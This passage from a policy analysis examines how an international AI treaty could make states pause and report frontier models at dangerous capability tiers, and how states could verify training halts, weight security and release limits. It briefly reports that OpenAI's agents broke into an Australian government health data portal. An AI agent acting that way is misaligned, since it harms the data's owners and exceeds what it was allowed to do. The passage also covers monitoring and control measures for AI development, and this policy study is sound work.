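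States' record on the 24-hour deadline is mixed. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies*, reports for the campaign group Third World Network that WHO sent states 255 verification requests in 2025 and that they answered only 61 percent within 24 hours. They did better on routine paperwork, with 191 of 197 submitting a self-assessment of their ability to handle emergencies.

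These figures cover replies to WHO's questions and do not show how many events states failed to report. An early review of the regulations found that some countries seemed to set a high threshold for notifying WHO. A new committee of states will help countries carry out the regulations, but it cannot penalise them. Most of the national officials who send the notices know their duties. Their difficulties are more often technical or political, and some lack the authority to act quickly. An AI treaty would therefore need a contact in each government with access to developers and permission to send a warning without weeks of consultation.

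### Changing a threshold without a new treaty

Governments update SOLAS's technical rules through tacit acceptance. Amendments to most of the technical annex take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half the world's tonnage do. Governments can therefore make very small changes without asking every parliament to approve them. For example, one amendment in UK Government's *Amendments Convention Safety of Life at Sea 1974* (2025) rewords a single paragraph on which older ships a noise rule covers.

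An AI treaty could put its thresholds and tests in such an annex. But SOLAS amendments normally take effect at least 18 months after adoption, and changes to the health regulations now take effect 12 months after WHO notifies states. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think compute thresholds may need revision every couple of months. Tacit acceptance would therefore be too slow unless a technical body could make interim changes, as the MIRI draft allows.

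The rule for blocking changes would also need rethinking. If negotiators replaced shipping tonnage with AI computing capacity, the United States, with roughly three-quarters of the total, could block any amendment alone, while China, with about 15 percent, would need a third of the parties to join it. China would be unlikely to accept this, so the treaty might require both countries' consent to loosen a tier.

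States may also opt out of new duties. Under the health regulations, states that do not reject an amendment in time are bound by it, but eleven, including the United States, rejected the 2024 package that created the new alert level. Seven of the eleven said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejection once they had it. For now, parties to the same regulations have different duties. A few exceptions may be tolerable in a health system shared by nearly 200 countries, but if the United States opted out of a new AI threshold, that threshold would not apply to several of the leading developers.

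### An illustration: the Critical cyber tier as a treaty duty

As an illustration, the table below rewrites OpenAI's Critical tier for cyberattacks as a duty on states. No government has proposed this duty, and all the time limits are invented. The threshold comes almost unchanged from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as OpenAI described it in August 2026.

| Element | What the treaty would require | Source |
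|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The tier covers a model that, without human involvement, can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general goal. Later models trained from such a model are covered until tests show otherwise. | Framework, except the last sentence |
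| Test | The state ensures that developers test new frontier models before internal use and give its AI institute a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. | Testing from the framework; the institute's access is added |
| Who decides | The national institute decides, and an institute from another party reviews the evidence. A third settles disagreements. The tier applies in the meantime if the developer or either institute cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. | Added, though OpenAI also acted on doubt in August 2026 |
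| Response | The state ensures that the developer halts training and use of the model, except for isolated safety tests, until the institutes approve safeguards that meet a published standard. The developer may release the model only after tests show that the safeguards work. | Halt and safeguards from the framework; the standard and approval are added |
| Deadline | The halt begins within 48 hours of the first doubt, and the institutes decide within 14 days whether the model has crossed the threshold. | Added |
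| Way back down | The restrictions end if the institutes find that the model is below the threshold. The developer can ask for a new decision every 30 days. | Added |
| Notice | The state informs the other parties within 24 hours of the first doubt, and again 72 hours before work resumes. | Added |
| Consequence | A state that misses a step must explain why within seven days. If it does not correct the failure, other parties may restrict chip exports to it and suspend their own duty to pause. | Added |

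The same rules would apply to the state's own models as a duty of result, meaning the state would have to achieve the required outcome. Most of the text is new, because OpenAI's framework mainly describes the danger and provides for a halt that lasts until the company decides to end it.

The hardest part to negotiate would be which outside institute decides whether the evidence meets the treaty's standard. A review by a rival state's institute could expose trade secrets, and a third institute would need the trust of both sides. Approval would mean that the evidence met the standard, but it would not certify the system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that tests cannot give confident assurance of safety.

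The events of August and September 2026 show roughly how the duty might work. The 24 hours for notice would have begun on the night of 6 August, when OpenAI first found that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's public announcement the next day would have given the other parties much of the information they needed.

All work on Astra except isolated safety tests would have had to stop by the night of 8 August, including work that met OpenAI's new controls. The institutes would have had to decide by 20 August, 12 days before OpenAI classified the model on 1 September.

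The sentence about later models would have mattered on 28 August, when OpenAI restarted its largest training run. That run was meant for future versions, so a duty limited to the existing Astra might not have covered it. Under the illustration, the institutes would have had to approve the safeguards before the restart, and the United States would have had to notify the other parties by 25 August. Release on 3 September would have depended on the institutes finishing their tests. The British institute had still not finished its monitoring tests, so the release would probably have come later.

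The duty would not have helped prevent the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved and that it had rated its earlier models High, one level below Critical. To cover such cases, a treaty would also need duties at a lower tier or a separate duty triggered by incidents.

### Models with published weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so the duty has to apply before publication. A developer might have to show that a model would stay below the threshold even after someone removed its refusals and trained it further at moderate cost. If the developer could not show this, the home state would have to block publication.

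Changes made to a model after its release are harder to police. A developer in one country might publish a model that is safely below the threshold, and a small group in another country might then train it further until it crosses the threshold. The state where the group works would have the duty to stop it, but might not know that the group exists. Under a duty of diligence, that state would not be in breach merely because it missed one hidden project, but it might be if it had ignored warnings or never tried to supervise the computing centres on its territory.

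Once a dangerous model's weights are public, states could still have a duty to notify and help one another. They could ask websites to remove copies, and warn hospitals, banks and power grid operators to fix the flaws the model could exploit. These measures would reduce the harm but would not restore control of the model.

### Developers that move

A developer might register a subsidiary in a country with weak rules. The Seabed Disputes Chamber saw a similar risk in seabed mining and warned against sponsoring states "of convenience". It therefore held that rich and poor sponsoring states have the same general duties.

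A treaty on tiers could make avoidance harder by placing duties on more than the state where a company is registered. The seabed convention makes a state responsible for companies that have its nationality and for those that it or its nationals effectively control. An AI treaty could extend this responsibility to the state where a model is trained. If an American company trained a model in a data centre in a Gulf state, the United States and the Gulf state would both have a duty to ensure that the company applied the safeguards.

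Shared responsibility might tempt each government to leave the work to the other. The Chamber concluded that when several states sponsor one mining company, an injured party can generally claim full compensation from any of them. The same rule for AI developers would give each government a reason to check that the other was doing its part. If the developer, its owners and its computers all moved to countries outside the treaty, the rule would not help, and the parties would have to rely on restricting access to chips and to their markets.

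### States with no frontier developer

Most countries have no company that could reach the Critical tier, so joining the treaty would at first require little of them. They would still need a law ready in case a developer arrived, an official who could receive warnings at any hour, and some knowledge of the large data centres on their territory. Without these, they might become the easiest places for developers to move to.

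The duties need not be equally demanding for every state. The Chamber held that the precautionary approach could require more of states with greater scientific and technical ability. A country without an AI institute might use one run by another party or a regional body, but it could not let a developer apply weaker safeguards.

These countries would also expect something in return for supporting rules that mainly protect an industry elsewhere. In the talks on the health regulations, developing countries asked for better access to medicines, technology and money. They won a commitment to equity and a mechanism to coordinate funding, but not the new fund they wanted. The seabed convention gave developing countries more, reserving half of the proposed mining areas for them and the Authority.

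For a cyber tier, the most useful thing states could get in return might be early help with defence. Even a country without its own AI industry can suffer an attack on its power grid. The notice could go to its government in confidence, as health warnings often do, along with fixes for any flaws the model had found. The developer would have to share those fixes before releasing the model, since attackers with access to it could use the same flaws.

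## Whether states could check each other's compliance

Suppose the United States told China that an American model had reached the Critical cyber tier, and that the developer had tested the model, secured its weights, restricted its release and stopped training it. China would want evidence for each claim. Chinese officials could gather some of it from abroad, but they would need access to the developer's records or buildings for most of it. That access could also reveal information the United States wants to keep secret. American officials checking a Chinese developer would face the same problem.

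| Claim | What outsiders can see | What requires access | What access could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the model | Published results | Test records, and the model itself | Dangerous abilities and test questions |
| The weights are secure | Almost nothing | Access logs, network plans and trial break-ins | Ways to steal the weights |
| Release is restricted | How the public product behaves | Customer lists, and records of internal and government use | Who uses the model, and for what |
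| Training has stopped | Power use and construction at known data centres | Records of what the chips are doing | Training methods, and the model's size and cost |

### Tests and release limits

An inspector checking a test needs to know that the developer tested the same model it later released. The developer could provide a hash of the tested model, a short code computed from the weight files that doesn't reveal the weights. If the model in use produces the same hash, it is the one the developer tested. But any change to the weights changes the hash, so a developer that often updates its models, as OpenAI does, would have to record a new hash and explain the change each time.

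The inspector would also need to know that the tests were thorough, and could repeat a random sample of them. These checks would not fix weaknesses in the tests themselves. The test records can also be dangerous to share. Astra's testers found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. A foreign inspector who read the full record before the software makers fixed those flaws would have had working attacks.

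A limit on release is the easiest response to check, because anyone with an account can try the product. For example, a foreign institute could ask the public version of Astra to exploit software flaws and check whether it does so as rarely as OpenAI reported. The institute should use accounts the developer can't recognise, or the developer could apply stricter filters to inspectors than to customers.

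The institute still could not see whether the developer had given a less restricted version to a favoured company or an army. Customer lists would help, but Astra's would also identify people who defend important computer systems, and a hostile state might target those people.

### Whether training has stopped

Satellite images and electricity records can show that a large data centre is running, but they can't easily show what it is being used for, because developers use the same kinds of chips to train models and to answer customers' questions. If a developer stopped training and sold the spare capacity, its power use might barely change. Outsiders could confirm that a whole site had shut down, but most tiers would require a halt to work on only one model.

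To confirm that, inspectors would need records of the jobs running on the chips. Anthropic plans to keep similar records for its own use at its automated-research threshold. It wants to have "eyes on everything", logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Inspectors could search such logs for forbidden training. But the developer would produce the logs, so inspectors would also need independent measurements, such as power readings from each part of the building, to find work missing from them.

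States would also need to detect training at secret sites. MIRI researchers estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips can perform about 10²² FLOP in a week. At that rate, 1,600 chips costing about $50 million could take a week to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would take about ten weeks on 16,000 chips costing about $500 million. Intelligence services have a better chance of noticing the larger project, so a treaty aimed at frontier models would be easier to police than one with MIRI's lower limit. The advantage is smaller if a state can secretly improve an existing model, which may take far less computing power than training a new one.

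How often inspectors need to visit depends on the length of the pause. In the earlier two-party example, a party gained from cheating only if the cheating went unnoticed for more than eight months, so monthly visits might be enough to deter it. Monthly visits would be of little use for a halt as short as OpenAI's 11-day one in September 2026.

Some researchers would rely less on visits. Finke describes proposals from 2025 under which the parties would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any party could stop another's development by withholding its key. Finke hopes states will build such a system but assumes in his analysis that they have not. Without it, he expects a great power that broke the treaty to face only minor material consequences, so its main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation. The keys would make enforcement much stronger, but each government would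 give its rivals the power to switch off part of its own economy, perhaps during a war.

Finke also warns that even a clear rule may not produce evidence that every party trusts. In his view, states accepted nuclear inspections that might otherwise have seemed too expensive or intrusive because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. If he is right, even with better measuring equipment, governments would accept AI inspections only if they feared advanced AI more than what an inspector might learn.

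### Security against the inspecting state

Security is especially awkward to inspect because the safeguards exist partly to keep the inspecting state out. Anthropic recommends the fourth RAND security level for its second and fourth thresholds. That level is meant to defend against state hackers, which for an American developer include China's.

An inspector who tests these defences properly will look for ways through them, and a thief could use any weakness the inspector finds until the developer fixes it. OpenAI could safely let METR and Redwood Research look for weaknesses in its internal systems because both wanted to help, but it could hardly show the same weaknesses to a rival state's intelligence service.

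The parties could send inspectors from a third country and let them report only whether the developer had passed. But a rival could infer from a failure that the weights might be easy to steal. To protect the weights, the inspectors could first report a failure to the developer and its home state, and inform the other parties after the repair. The other parties would then not know about the breach while it lasted.

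Inspectors who stay on site would themselves be a security risk. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, from causing a catastrophe. A developer that followed this advice would have to apply similar controls to inspectors, which would limit what they could see.

The problem might shrink if parties to a credible safety regime did not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights, as Anthropic suggests. That suggestion makes sense if the only worry is that a thief would run the model without safeguards, because a member state would have to apply safeguards to stolen models too.

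But governments also steal technology for commercial and military advantage, and a safety treaty would not remove those motives. After meeting Chinese leaders in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The saving would also be small if another state with skilled hackers did not join the treaty, because developers would still have to defend against it.

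The suggestion is also partly circular. States would need inspections to show that the regime was credible, but would want confidence in the regime before letting inspectors near their security measures. If the treaty failed, nobody could recover weights that a former partner had copied. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which might not give a developer time to rebuild its defences. Lower security might be reasonable after many years of successful inspections, but that possibility is a poor reason to expect that states could start them.

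### The access outsiders have now

Anthropic has detailed rules for outside review of its Risk Reports, but it requires a review only when its trust requests one or when a report on a model past the automated-research threshold is heavily redacted. The company chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. The company also wants to avoid review teams that depend entirely on AI developers for work.

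The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before reviewers receive it. Reviewers get it within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to move their review ahead of the board's but does not yet require this.

Anthropic may withhold from reviewers only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to protect its legal rights. Reviewers may not publish confidential details such as a model's design, size or cost, but they can otherwise criticise the report freely. They also judge whether Anthropic was right to keep parts of it from the public.

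A treaty could use the same method, with a few trusted reviewers reading everything and other governments seeing only their conclusions. But the legal exception would matter more between states, because export controls or secrecy laws might keep a foreign reviewer from the most important sections. The policy also entitles reviewers to read a report but not to test the model or examine the company's logs, so they can find weak reasoning more easily than false facts.

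Government institutes can test some models directly, but even friendly governments have trouble getting enough time or access, as the British institute found with Astra and the EU with Mythos. The American government's system for examining models before release is voluntary. A Chinese institute would face greater legal and political obstacles than a British one, so the present arrangements offer little to China, which would most need to check American developers.

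The pledges of September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in AI companies could fill some of the gaps. An embedded evaluator could see when a training run stops and restarts, whereas someone reviewing a report learns only what the company wrote. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but took three weeks to announce it. An embedded evaluator could have told other governments the same day, if permitted. A treaty would have to give evaluators the right to do so and let the other parties help choose them.

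### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most, have discussed AI risks before. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In 2026, alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos revived interest in an emergency channel.

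The United States and China began a new dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their summit that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that it would take place in November.

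The Chinese side seems to have wanted to discuss thresholds. People involved in its negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a Chinese state-media account, that the November talks would take up specific problems. The account's article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed standards for grading AI risks and a shared definition of a major risk among the practical next steps. It also called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen to a side that failed to report one. These are some elements of an escalation duty, but the article does not show that American officials had agreed to discuss them.

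On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would help each government understand the other's evidence, but would not oblige either to show its results.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement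 on "minimum guardrails", but did not define them.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to one Taiwanese newspaper report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government is known to have published a result, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place or dealt with thresholds. On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days.

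In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that talks between the United States and China should go beyond incidents and next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, however, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

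### Whether notice without inspection is worth having

An incident channel would be useful even if neither state could inspect the other. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal. If they had broken into a Chinese government system instead, Beijing might have suspected a deliberate American attack. With a quick warning, the United States could have explained what had happened and helped Chinese engineers stop the agents. The United States would have had good reason to send the warning, and China could have checked it against the records of its own damaged system.

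A state could issue a false warning that calls a deliberate attack an accident, but the receiving state would have its own evidence and would not have to accept the explanation. American and Chinese military officials already discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, and met in Shanghai to do so in November. In those encounters, too, both sides can usually see that something has happened.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. California's 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents would be far too slow for a warning meant to prevent a crisis. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China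 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

If one state notifies another that a model has reached a tier, the notice is less valuable without inspection. Nothing may have happened outside the company yet, so the other state has little to compare the notice with. It also can't tell whether silence means that no model has reached the tier, that a developer has hidden one, or that a government has decided not to report it. Relying on a notice that training has stopped is even riskier, because if the notice is false, the state that believes it may pause while its rival continues.

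A state could make such notices easier to check later by sending with each one a hash of the developer's test records and training logs. The hash would not reveal the files' contents, but if a dispute arose and inspectors gained access to the files, they could use it to confirm that nobody had changed them since the notice. They could not tell from the hash whether the files were accurate to begin with, so they would still need independent records from the data centre.
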